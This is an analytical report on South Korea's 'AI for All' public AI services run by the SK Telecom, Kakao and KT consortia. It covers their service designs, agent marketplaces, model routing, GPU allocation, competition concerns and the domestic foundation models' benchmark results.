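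The answers about what people want are more informative. Accuracy and quality were the most common reason for choosing an AI service, at 31.8%, followed by convenience and links to other services at 30.6%. The most popular field was everyday uses such as shopping, entertainment and transport, at 31.1%, followed by public administration at 23.6% and health and care at 20%.

A third of respondents said they looked forward to SK Telecom's expertise in protecting personal data. That view is generous, given that hackers stole the SIM data of more than 20 million of the company's customers in 2025. The survey also did not include the customers who left after the theft.

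홍 reports separate results for teenagers, who favoured everyday uses, and for people in their fifties, who had relatively high hopes for help with public administration. The article gives no separate results for people in their sixties or older, who have the most to gain from an AI that answers the phone.

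## Kakao: AI inside the KakaoTalk messenger

Kakao plans to offer its AI for All service through KakaoTalk, so users won't have to install a new app. Most people who have never tried AI already have the messenger. The service is called 톡톡박사, roughly "Dr. TokTok", and users will talk to a character named 복심이, according to 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*. The character's name resembles the Korean word for a trusted confidant.

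Kakao also wants to run a marketplace within the service where other companies can offer their own agents. Korean start-ups could gain an audience they would struggle to reach alone. But Kakao, which owns the country's main messenger, would also gain influence over which agents people use, with help from public money.

### How people will open it

Users will find the service in KakaoTalk's friends tab or chat list, 김 reports. Tapping it opens a web page, which also works on a PC. *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* (변, 2026) explains that 톡톡박사 is therefore a separate service linked from KakaoTalk. Most users will hardly notice the difference, but it allows Kakao to link to the service from other places later. Kim Se-woong, a Kakao vice president, gave Government24, the state's website for certificates and applications, as an example of such a place.

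The opening screen will suggest questions about subjects such as welfare benefits and festivals. Yoo Yong-ha, who leads the product, says people won't need to know which tool to use or to word their request perfectly.

Kakao aims for 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million by the end of 2027. Its chief executive, Chung Shin-a, told a briefing on 4 September that the company wanted 30 million by 2030. The first target is about a tenth of the 49 million KakaoTalk users reported by the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. Kim said Kakao had looked at the early growth of KakaoPay, its payment service, which also started inside the messenger. He admitted the figure was partly an ambition, according to 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스*.

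Kakao plans to attract users with banners and KakaoTalk notifications instead of cash rewards. This approach is cheap, and few competitors could copy it. Kakao said it would use its beta test to see how many people come back after a first try.

### From a search to a payment

Kakao's goal is to let people search, apply for public services, shop, book and pay in one chat, as 최 and 윤 report. The following example is invented, but it follows the design Kakao has described:

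1. The user asks which festivals are on near Busan this weekend, and the chatbot searches and lists them.
2. The user picks one and asks for a room for two nearby. The service passes the dates, place and number of guests to a booking agent.
3. The agent finds rooms that are free, and the user chooses one.
4. The agent fills in the booking and shows the date, price and cancellation terms.
5. The user approves the payment, and the confirmation appears in the chat.

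The approval in step 5 is the main protection against a serious mistake. Kakao expects to require approval for payments and outgoing messages in Kanana Space, a separate assistant it is developing (정, 2026, *카톡에 "업무 메시지 정리해줘" 요청하니 라이언이 "11시까지 회신해야"⋯12월 시범 운영*). The same rule would suit 톡톡박사.

Users can safely expect only the search in step 1 to be available on 15 December. Kakao plans to add some basic agent functions by the end of the year but, like the other consortia, is leaving specialist agents until 2027. Early users may therefore get a list of hotels and have to book one themselves.

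### Three layers behind one chat

According to 김, Kakao plans to link the three layers the tender required in a single service: a general chatbot, public-service agents and specialist agents. The specialist agents will handle fields such as jobs, finance, health, tax, education and care.

Users make requests through KakaoTalk, the web page or the telephone. A platform shared by all three passes each request to an agent, which carries it out using any outside services it needs.

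At Kakao's developer conference on 14 October, Yoo gave the example of a user asking which welfare benefits suit them. The AI asks about their circumstances and where they live before suggesting any. In the full version, a public-service agent would then check the user's identity, obtain the documents and submit the application. If the user can't finish in one sitting, a KakaoTalk notification or text message would tell them what to do next. Kim said in a joint interview with LG Uplus that the aim was for people to actually receive the document or scholarship.

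Some requests involve more than one layer. Someone who has just lost a job may need unemployment benefit, which is a public service, and job openings, which a specialist agent would find. Kakao wants several agents to cooperate on such requests.

How the platform hands a question to an agent therefore matters. A request for help with the rent could lead to a housing benefit or a bank loan. If the platform sends it straight to a bank's agent, the user could end up in debt when they were entitled to the benefit. Because Shinhan Bank belongs to the consortium, Kakao should explain how the platform chooses an agent and whether partners get any preference. A sensible rule would be to check for public support before offering a financial product.

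Kakao also wants to let people create agents by describing them, starting in 2027. In Yoo's example, a user asks for an agent that helps book health check-ups, then sets its role, the order of its tasks and when it must ask for confirmation. This could be useful for repeated chores, though many people would probably prefer a ready-made agent.

### PlayMCP and the agent marketplace

Kakao plans to have outside developers and start-ups list their own agents in the marketplace, where users would choose the ones they need, as in an app store. Developers could first test their agents on PlayMCP, an open platform that Kakao has run since August 2025.

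PlayMCP is based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to connect to outside data, services and tools. Anthropic created the protocol, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also use it. A developer sets up an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to an AI. ChatGPT for Kakao, a version of OpenAI's chatbot in KakaoTalk, already uses a PlayMCP tool that looks up school meals. When a parent asks what is for lunch, the model can send the school and date to the tool and use the menu it returns to answer.

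PlayMCP had 468 public servers on 16 September, up from 15 a year earlier, and AI services called them about 109,000 times a day, according to *카카오 '플레이MCP' 서버 1년 새 31배 늘었다…에이전트 생태계 확장* (변, 2026). The growth shows that developers are interested, but the calls include tests. If Kakao reached 5 million monthly users and each used one outside tool once a month, they would generate 5 million calls a month, compared with about 3.3 million now.

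Kakao is preparing checks to stop outside agents from taking personal data without permission or harming users. It would need to repeat these checks after listing an agent, because a developer can often change a tool on its own server after approval. Kakao would also need to remove agents quickly when something goes wrong.

The marketplace also includes companies that could not join the consortium. Kim said the tender made formal membership difficult for start-ups whose losses had eaten into their paid-in capital, as is common for young companies. Kakao set up a separate alliance for them and for later arrivals. By mid-October the alliance had 19 members, in addition to the 15 in the consortium.

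### What LG and the other partners contribute

LG Uplus runs the AI models and the GPUs, while Kakao builds the service and brings the users. Ko Jin-tae, an LG Uplus executive, said his company was strong in models and infrastructure but would have needed enormous resources to develop a public service alone. LG Uplus hopes to use the experience in its business with corporate customers.

The consortium plans to combine two models from Kakao's Kanana family with two from LG AI Research's EXAONE family, which includes K-EXAONE. LG's models help the consortium meet the rule that at least 30% must come from other Korean developers.

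LG Uplus is also working on an AI that people can use by making a phone call. Kakao and LG Uplus plan to release a "lite" version this year and expand it in stages, 김 reports. The idea is similar to SK Telecom's, and it could help the people KakaoTalk serves least well, such as those without a smartphone. But in its 2 December announcement, the ministry presents 톡톡박사 as a KakaoTalk service, so the phone version may not be ready at launch.

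LG Electronics is to make the AI available through home appliances. 안 and 정 also list Shinhan Bank, Seoul National University Hospital and the medical AI company Lunit, whose expertise is most relevant to the finance and health agents. A famous hospital's name may lead users to trust medical answers more than they should. Kakao could reduce this risk by marking which information the hospital's doctors have checked.

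Because the companies divide the work, some of what users tell Kakao may pass to LG Uplus for processing. Kim has asked the government for clearer rules on sharing data and obtaining consent.

### The AI that KakaoTalk already has

톡톡박사 will join several other AI services in the same messenger.

| Service | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Kakao | Brings OpenAI's chatbot into KakaoTalk | Available |
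| Kanana in KakaoTalk | Follows the context of a conversation and offers help without being asked | Available |
| AI 국민비서 (roughly "AI citizens' secretary") | Helps with public services, in cooperation with the interior ministry | Available |
| Kanana Space | Answers spoken requests anywhere in the messenger | Closed beta from December |
| 톡톡박사 | Offers a general chatbot, with more agents to follow | Due on 15 December |

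It is hard to tell how well people have received the existing services. 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*, describes ChatGPT for Kakao and Kanana in KakaoTalk but gives no user numbers. 박 (2026), in *PC 카카오톡에서도 '챗GPT 포 카톡' 된다*, reports that Kakao extended ChatGPT for Kakao to the PC version of the messenger in July. This suggests the company thought the product worth continuing, but it is little evidence of how many people use or like it. The PlayMCP figures count requests to tools, not people.

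The list also creates a problem for the project, because users who are disappointed by a Korean model could switch to ChatGPT without leaving KakaoTalk. This is good for them, but it makes the messenger a weaker defence against dependence on foreign AI than its reach suggests. PlayMCP can also connect Kakao's services to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, so Korean developers' tools may improve the foreign competitors.

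Kakao has commercial reasons to promote its other assistants. It plans a corporate split that would create Kakao AI, a business focused on KakaoTalk and AI that aims for about 1 trillion won in AI revenue in 2030. If Kanana Space earns money while 톡톡박사 mostly adds costs, Kakao may be tempted to put its best features in Kanana Space. Having five assistants in one messenger could also confuse the beginners AI for All is supposed to help.

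### Does public money strengthen a dominant platform?

The practical reason to use KakaoTalk is its reach, which the state could not easily match with its own app. Kakao is also the challenger to foreign services in the general chatbot market, so a successful 톡톡박사 could increase competition there.

The worry is that Kakao will use its strength in messaging to gain control of AI agents, with the state paying part of the cost. In November, a headline from the news agency Newspim asked whether the market would stay open once the government had built up AI platforms. According to 김, people in the industry expected Kakao to use the state's GPUs to improve its own models and services as well as AI for All. On 4 September, ZDNet Korea reported that the government would give more GPUs to services with more users. Allocating GPUs by demand makes sense, but it also rewards companies for their existing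 audiences.

Kim answers that users will get better services if several providers compete. Kakao also says the marketplace is a way for start-ups to find customers. Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, promised to keep future support fair and objective. He said the three consortia would compete for users and on quality while working together to expand the Korean AI industry.

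These replies are reasonable for chatbots, since choosing three companies instead of one gives users alternatives, and SK Telecom and KT are large enough to put pressure on Kakao. But treating the three consortia fairly does not guarantee that a small company selling through one of them will be treated fairly. In the joint interview, Kim also said that Kakao would give priority to its consortium partners' technical needs when developing the platform. An independent tax start-up could therefore have to compete with one of those partners on a platform designed around the partner's needs.

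MCP is an open standard, so a developer that builds a tool for PlayMCP can also connect it to other AI services that support MCP. This gives the developer some protection, because it doesn't have to start again if Kakao treats it badly. But a developer that leaves can't take KakaoTalk's users with it, and those users may be a small company's main reason to join.

South Korea's parliament has reopened its debate on a law for online platforms. At a seminar on 22 September organised by the Korea Internet Corporations Association and two academic groups, speakers argued for self-regulation and for policies that protect users' choice. Without waiting for a new law, the ministry could take the narrower step of requiring Kakao, in return for the GPUs, to publish the marketplace's fees and ranking rules, apply them equally to its partners and give reasons when it rejects an agent.

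## KT: AI on a search portal, television and partner sites

KT has named its service 이음큐브 ("Ieum Cube"; *ieum* means joining). It will have an app and a website, and KT plans to offer the same AI in the Daum search portal, on its Genie TV service and inside other companies' shopping and property sites. Kakao, by contrast, wants to bring other companies' agents into its own messenger.

This is a sensible plan for a company without a popular messenger, because people could try the AI while doing things they already do. But much of it probably won't be ready on 15 December. The first version will mainly answer questions, and the television service is still being planned.

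### A button on partner sites

이 (2026) reports in *"앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수* that KT doubts general search and conversation will attract people who are used to ChatGPT. KT therefore developed Ieum Inside, which lets another company add the AI to its own service. KT supplies a software development kit (a package of ready-made code), and the other company puts a bubble-shaped button on its pages. Companies outside the consortium can also apply.

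Lee Jin-hyung, the KT executive in charge, gave an example on 11 September. A shopper looking at window-mounted air conditioners on Danawa, a price comparison site, presses the button. The AI asks where the shopper will install the unit, compares available products and helps them buy one. This could save someone who didn't know that the unit has to fit the window frame from an expensive mistake.

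The AI needs current product data to do this. KT plans to connect it directly to partners' databases, which goes further than the MCP standard that Kakao's marketplace uses. Lee calls this "open MCP", as 서 (2026) reports in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용"*. Direct connections should give more reliable prices than a chatbot that reads web pages, but each one is likely to take more work, and partners have to trust KT with more of their data.

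By September another five to seven companies had asked to join, including some in finance and in hotel and restaurant booking. Lee said they would be too late for the December launch and that KT would add partners as they became ready in February and March.

### What the partners contribute

The consortium has 17 members including KT, all listed in Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service* (2026). These five services matter most to ordinary users:

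- **Daum (search):** provides search results and the accounts people will use to log in. KT also wants to connect searches to Daum's finance pages, email and online communities.
- **Zigbang (property):** provides listings, and alerts when a home the user is interested in has a new listing or sale price.
- **Danawa (price comparison):** provides product data for comparing goods. Its owner, ConnectWave, is the consortium member.
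- **Musinsa (fashion):** lets shoppers ask for recommendations and comparisons while they browse clothes.
- **EBS (education):** the public education broadcaster provides lessons. The AI is meant to match its explanations to a child's age and level, and to add 3D illustrations and material from the study app Qanda.

KT promises to help small businesses by analysing why their sales are falling, suggesting state support and checking application documents (Han, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents 'AI for All'*).

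Danawa fits this role better than Musinsa because it compares prices across many sellers, while Musinsa earns money when people buy on its own site. If someone asks Ieum Cube for a winter coat, it should show whether it searched one shop or several. It should also show which sites it searched for property, since the best flat may be listed on a competitor of Zigbang.

### From the television to the phone

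Suppose a woman asks Genie TV one evening to find a flat within her budget and within 40 minutes of her office. The AI suggests areas and apartment blocks, with recent sale prices and the shops and schools nearby. She likes two of the blocks, and on the train the next morning she opens the Ieum Cube app to ask if anything new has come up there. She doesn't have to name the blocks because the app carries over the previous evening's conversation.

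The property search follows an example that KT and Daum gave at a trade fair in October, reported by 박 (2026) in *"말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격*. The switch between devices is invented, but it follows from KT's promise of a single AI across app, web and television, which 안 (2026) describes in *KT 컨소시엄, 모두의 AI 프로젝트 '이음' 공개*.

She probably won't be able to do all this on 15 December. She is most likely to be able to do the search, because the ministry presented property and shopping information as Ieum Cube's main features on 2 December. The ministry also said in that announcement that KT was going to support television, 김 reports.

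KT's earlier descriptions of the first version were even narrower. The October beta covered the weather, everyday information, shares, people and entertainment. A user could search for a drama, for example, and get its plot, its cast and the actors' other work. At a consortium meeting on 12 October, KT said it would connect more of the partners' services after the launch, according to *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026). Bookings and payments will also come in stages, partly because KT wants to check how often the AI misunderstands a request and books something the user didn't want.

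When Ieum Cube reaches the television, it will need a way to identify who is using it. The service starts with Daum accounts, but families share a television. If the television stays logged in to a mother's account, her son's questions about trainers will get mixed up with her search for a flat, and he may see that she is planning to move. KT could avoid this by having each person choose a profile, or by letting viewers send a result to their own phone without saving anything on the television.

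Genie TV already has an AI agent. Telecompaper's *KT launches AI-powered Genie TV Set-top Box A2* describes how viewers can find a programme by its plot, cast or mood and ask questions while watching. KT therefore has experience answering questions on a television, but viewers may not understand why they have two AIs.

Television could suit older people who rarely use apps, though only in homes that subscribe to Genie TV. KT also plans large text, a simplified mode and voice control. It wants to offer help in person through its shops and its IT Supporters, who teach digital skills. This help may be more useful to people who have never used a chatbot than access through another screen.

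### A memory for interests and unfinished tasks

If the user consents, Ieum Cube is meant to store their interests, schedule and unfinished tasks, 김 reported in August. It would also draw on earlier conversations and searches, so two people could get different answers to the same question.

The memory for unfinished tasks looks the most useful. Han gives the example of someone who has just signed a lease and still has to register the new address, redirect their post and transfer the utility accounts. These tasks can stretch over several weeks and are easy to forget. An ordinary chatbot can explain each one when asked, but an AI that remembers the lease could remind the user of them at the right time.

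The memory can also be wrong. A man who buys baby clothes for a colleague may get months of suggestions for new parents. This is only annoying in a fashion shop, but a wrong assumption about his household could matter if the AI used it to suggest benefits.

These memories are also commercially valuable. A lender or a removal company would like to know who is about to move, and the consortium includes the payment company BC Card. KT should let users see and delete what the AI has stored and choose which partners can use it, whatever consent the law requires. Someone may be happy for Zigbang to know their budget for a flat but not want a card company to know it.

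### How the models share the work

KT relies mainly on a model from another company, Upstage's Solar. The table combines the roles that 박, 이 and 서 report.

| Model | Developer | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | Difficult reasoning and tasks with several steps |
| Solar Mini 4 | Upstage | Everyday conversation and simple questions |
| Motif | Motif Technologies | Long documents |
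| Mi:dm | KT | Combining text with images or sound |
| Varco | NC AI | 3D content and sound |
| Luxia | Saltlux | Public services |

This arrangement should easily meet the requirement that at least 30% come from other Korean developers. It also makes Ieum Cube's quality depend more on Upstage than on KT's own model.

A KT system called Token Factory routes each request to a model based on the question's type and difficulty. 박 gives the example of a user who asks whether they can get help with rent from a local scheme for young people. A small model first works out what the user wants. More capable models then find the official notice, read its attachments and check the conditions, and the user receives a list of steps and documents. At first, the AI will explain how to fill in the form instead of completing it, because Daum wants to limit the risk of leaking personal data.

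KT has not disclosed how Token Factory measures difficulty, or what it does when the small model misjudges a question. Even a short question, such as "Do I still qualify if I live with my brother?", can be hard because the answer may be in an exception deep in the rules. If the small model answers alone, it may give a confident wrong answer, and the user won't know that a better model was available. KT could send every question about eligibility or money to its strongest model, which would cost more but prevent some of the most harmful mistakes.

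### Chips, and how far they will stretch

Routing also saves computing power. Cha Kyung-hoon, who leads KT's agent platform team, said Token Factory cuts token use by about 16–20%. Besides choosing smaller models, it reuses earlier results and shortens the input text.

KT says this shortening can remove up to 80% of the input. The risk is that dropping one exception from a benefit notice could reverse the answer. The system also handles reading a question and writing the answer as separate jobs, because they make different demands on the hardware. KT expects this separation to increase the tokens it can process per minute by about 31%.

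Lee estimates a more modest overall effect, in which 100 state GPUs would do the work of 121. KT is receiving either 128 or 256 GPUs this year. With 128, the gain would equal about 27 extra GPUs. At 5 million monthly users, that would reduce the load from about 39,000 users per GPU to 32,000. Growth to 10 million users would more than cancel this saving.

KT keeps a buffer of about 20% and will add its own GPUs if demand exceeds it. Beyond that, Lee could not rule out slowing or restricting the service when too many people use it. Slower answers might still comply with the ban on usage caps. But 이 reports that KT may also adjust how much people can use during a surge, which would be hard to distinguish from a cap for essential functions.

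Some of the work will run on Korean NPUs, chips designed for AI calculations, supplied by Rebellions. Lablup and VESSL AI supply software that helps KT use its GPUs efficiently. KT calls the combination of Korean chips, models, cloud and networks an "AI full stack", according to mt.co.kr's *KT to Build 'AI Full Stack' from Domestic NPU to Cloud* (2026).

However, the state's GPUs are all from Nvidia, and KT has not said what share of requests the Rebellions chips will handle. A new American export restriction could stop KT from buying more Nvidia chips, though it would not switch off the ones KT already has. Even a small share of the requests would help Rebellions by letting it test its chips on a service with millions of users.

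### Who are the 60 million users?

KT said in its August bid presentation that its partners had more than 60 million users combined, Han reports. By September, 이 was describing the figure as the partners' combined points of contact with users, which is more accurate because the total counts many people more than once.

Even if all 52 million residents used one of these services, at least 8 million of the 60 million would be repeats. The true number of repeats must be much higher, since someone who searches on Daum, buys shoes from Musinsa and looks at flats on Zigbang counts three times. The total is 30 million people if the average user appears twice, and 20 million if they appear three times.

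Lee also mentioned 48 million existing accounts that KT could use to attract people to the new service. That number has a similar weakness, because one person can have several accounts and many people no longer use email accounts they opened years ago.

KT's own plans are a better guide than the advertised reach. In September it was considering an initial target of no more than 5 million monthly users, a twelfth of that reach, and wanted a system that could handle up to 20 million in 2027, according to 김. If the partners reach 30 million different people, one in six would have to use the AI every month to meet even the first target, which is ambitious for a service offered through a button on a shopping page.

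The same double counting could distort the results after launch. If one person used Ieum Cube in the app, on Daum and on Danawa in the same month, KT could report three users. User numbers may affect KT's share of the GPUs, so the ministry should require KT to count each person once. This would be fairly easy wherever people log in with a Daum account.

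## The domestic models and how good they are

The three services will run mostly on Korean models, which do well in mathematics and the Korean language but trail the best foreign models on harder tasks. Bae says the services reach 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, but he has not named the test he is relying on. The Korean models can score close to their foreign rivals or far behind them, depending on the questions.

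### A contest with fewer teams each time

Several of the models come from the national foundation model project. When the science ministry started it in June 2025, the target was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The list of teams has changed several times since then:

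- **Summer 2025:** The ministry picks five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Kakao and KT fail to win places.
- **January 2026:** Naver Cloud and NC AI go out after the first stage.
- **Early 2026:** The start-up Motif Technologies joins through an additional call for teams, as 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*, recounts.
- **18 August 2026:** Motif goes out after the second stage.
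- **February 2027:** The ministry is due to choose two finalists from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It had originally planned to do so by the end of 2026.

The first stage gave 40 of its 100 points to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and LG scored highest with 33.6. The second stage kept that share but drew most of it from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that combines many tests into one index. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the marks.

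| Part of the second stage | Maximum | Highest mark | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean state benchmark | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8, according to 이. Motif had by far the best index score, 47 against LG's 31, but converting the scores to contest points cut its lead over LG from 16 points to about 4. LG outscored Motif by about 7 points on the other parts and finished 3.2 points ahead.

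Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said Motif's model had scored lower on usability, which was heavily weighted (*독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*, by 정, 2026). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting (*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, by Lee, 2026), and the elimination stood.

LG came last on the index but first with the public panel, which suggests that the panel valued different qualities from those the index measures. Asking ordinary people makes sense for a public chatbot, but an agent that checks someone's eligibility for a benefit may need more of the skills that the harder tests measure. Bae himself said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

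### Which contest models are in the services

All three services use at least one model family from a team still in the contest. Kakao and KT also use models of their own that are not in the contest.

| Model family | Developer | Main use in AI for All | Place in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | SK Telecom | Third stage |
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | Kakao | Third stage |
| Solar | Upstage | KT | Third stage |
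| Motif | Motif Technologies | KT | Out in August 2026 |
| Varco | NC AI | KT | Developer out in January 2026 |
| Kanana | Kakao | Kakao | Not in the contest |
| Mi:dm | KT | KT | Not in the contest |
| Luxia | Saltlux | KT | Not in the contest |

Upstage's contest model is Solar Open 2, while KT has named Solar Pro 4 and Solar Mini 4 for its service. All three are Upstage Solar models, but a score for Solar Open 2 doesn't show how well the other two perform.

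### Size and cost

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A model with more parameters can hold more knowledge but takes more computing power to run. All four second-stage models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the computing power needed by using only some of the parameters for each token. The sizes below come from 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, and the August index scores come from another article by 서.

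| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Longest input | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 262,144 tokens | 31 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 262,144 tokens | 35 |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13 billion | 262,144 tokens | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | About 1 million tokens | 37 |

The two largest models scored lowest on the index. They also use more than twice as many parameters per token as the other two, which matters for a service that has to answer millions of people with a few hundred GPUs. The state's expert and user scores may reflect qualities that the index doesn't measure.

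Kakao's and KT's own models are harder to assess. An older Kakao model, Kanana-1.5-8B, had 8 billion parameters, according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), but that is weak evidence about the Kanana models in the new service.

### How the developers trained them

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens of text, code and other material. The company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a computing budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, the same number of GPUs that all three AI for All consortia now share. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion tokens available, more than it could train on within that budget, so it filtered them for quality and saved the most difficult material for the later stages of training.

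A.X K2 can either reason at length before answering or reply at once. SK Telecom taught it the difference by pairing each training prompt with one answer of each kind. Quick replies suit phone calls, while a question about tax might justify longer reasoning.

Upstage copied 5.69 billion of Solar Open 2's parameters, about 2.3% of the total, from its own previous model and started the rest from random values. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, this method cut the training text needed to reach a given level of performance by 42%. Upstage then trained the full model on about 12 trillion tokens, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). More than 80% of the training mixture was in English, and about 60% was AI-generated.

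Upstage designed Solar to process Korean efficiently. For the same Korean text, foreign models' tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, produce 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar's. Since a model works token by token, a Korean service built on Solar can save computing power even when a foreign model is equally capable.

LG more than tripled the size of its contest model, from 236 billion to 750 billion parameters. In LG's own tests, the average score across 24 benchmarks rose from 63.3 to 70.1 (*LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*, by 권 and 서, 2026). Lim Woo-hyung, who helps lead LG AI Research, admitted that the gain might look modest, but called it a technical check LG had to go through to compete with the largest foreign models (*'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*, by 박, 2026).

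Motif says it designed the architecture of Motif 3 itself rather than adapting a foreign open model. With 30 developers and about 700 state GPUs, it had a preview version ready in around five months, according to 서. KT needs Motif's written permission to use the model commercially. SK Telecom and LG, by contrast, let anyone use, change and redistribute their contest models for free.

### What makes a model domestic

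AI for All adopts the contest's central criterion for independence, which is training from scratch. The developer has to start with random parameters and do the training itself. A company that takes a finished Chinese model and trains it a little further on Korean text would not meet this criterion.

A dispute tested this rule during the first stage of the contest. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived its first Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He apologised after Upstage presented its training records at a public session.

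Naver's contest model used a vision encoder with parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts an image into a form the language model can process. Naver argued that it had chosen a proven outside component and had developed the core of the model itself. The ministry decided that the model did not meet the independence criteria and eliminated Naver. It said developers could use open-source designs but, at a minimum, had to reset the parameters and train them themselves.

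Under this rule, a domestic model can still contain a lot of foreign work. A.X K2 handles long texts with a method from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and much of its English training text comes from an Nvidia collection. SK Telecom also used other developers' open models to generate some of the training data. Solar Open 2 took over parameters from Upstage's own earlier model, but its design also builds on published foreign research.

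Every developer borrows published methods, so it would be unreasonable to demand a model without foreign ideas. The rule about parameters is a workable standard. It gives Korean engineers experience of the whole process, which they will need to build the next model.

If a company has downloaded an open foreign model and runs it on servers in South Korea, the developer can't switch it off. That model would protect against a sudden loss of access nearly as well as A.X K2. The case for training from scratch is stronger in the long run, because foreign developers could stop releasing their best models.

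### Scores beside foreign models

In August, the contest used an index that combined nine tests, covering office work, banking tasks, coding, difficult science, long documents and whether a model invents facts. In July, Motif's preview version scored 44, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best open models at the time. The final version reached 47, but the three models that stayed in the contest scored between 31 and 37.

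Foreign models have since improved. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. These scores come from a new version of the index with different and mostly private tests, so Motif's 47 on the earlier version does not show that it is ahead of Kimi.

A.X K2's results on single tests are more informative. SK Telecom compared it with six foreign open models:

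- **Mathematics:** A.X K2 came first on AIME26, a set of competition problems, with 97.1. The others scored between 85.4 and 96.7.
- **Korean:** It came first on KMMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, with 80.5 against 66.6 to 78.8.
- **Work on a computer:** It came last on Terminal Bench, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands. It scored 36.0, and the others between 51.3 and 65.9.
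- **Searching the web:** It also came last on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, with 9.3 against 13.4 to 29.1.

SK Telecom ran some of these tests itself and took the other results from Artificial Analysis. The company had a strong incentive to present its model well, so the two last-place results are credible. Both were in tests of the skills that matter most for an agent. SK Telecom says it gave the model only limited training in such tasks, which leaves room for improvement before the agents arrive in 2027.

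LG reports faster progress. On 9 November it released K-EXAONE 2.5, which has had further training and was level with leading Chinese open models in LG's own tests. It scored 78.0 on BrowseComp, against 75.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 79.0 for GLM 5.3, according to 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*. LG also says that the combined score on 24 measures rose by more than 70% in eight weeks. The starting score can't be the July average of 70.1 on the same scale, because a 70% rise would take it above 100.

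If outside tests confirm LG's results, Kakao would have a much stronger model available than the August score of 31 suggests. LG plans to finish its third-stage model in January, too late for the launch of AI for All.

#### Seoul National University's test

The best outside evidence on Kanana and Mi:dm comes from researchers at Seoul National University, who tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean. 서 (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that the foreign models came first in all seven areas. The last column is the Korean score as a share of the foreign one.

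| Area | Best Korean model | Best foreign model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Kanana-2, 95.41 | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.12 | 96% |
| Difficult science | Kanana-2, 88.52 | GPT-5.5, 97.77 | 91% |
| Following instructions | Kanana-2, 76.58 | Gemma 4, 85.02 | 90% |
| Understanding literature | Mi:dm 2.0, 86.65 | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.76 | 88% |
| Mathematics | A.X 4.0 Light, 82.18 | GPT-5.5, 96.29 | 85% |
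| Understanding emotions | EXAONE 4.0, 61.06 | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.23 | 77% |
| Common sense and context | EXAONE 4.0, 69.77 | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.37 | 75% |

Kakao's model was not in the contest, but it led the Korean models in three areas. However, the researchers tested older models from SK Telecom and LG, whose contest entries, A.X K2 and K-EXAONE, would probably have done better. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models than the ones in the table.

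### Is it really 90%?

Reports differ on what Bae told the Cabinet on 1 December. AsiaOne reported him as saying that the technology will be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services. According to 김, he said that it had already reached 90% or more, and that the original aim had been to match free foreign versions. A day later he described the services as "on par".

These statements differ, because "almost 90%" of "some" paid services allows for better services, while "on par" means there is no gap. Neither Bae nor the ministry has named the paid services in the comparison or published a test that would show which statement is right.

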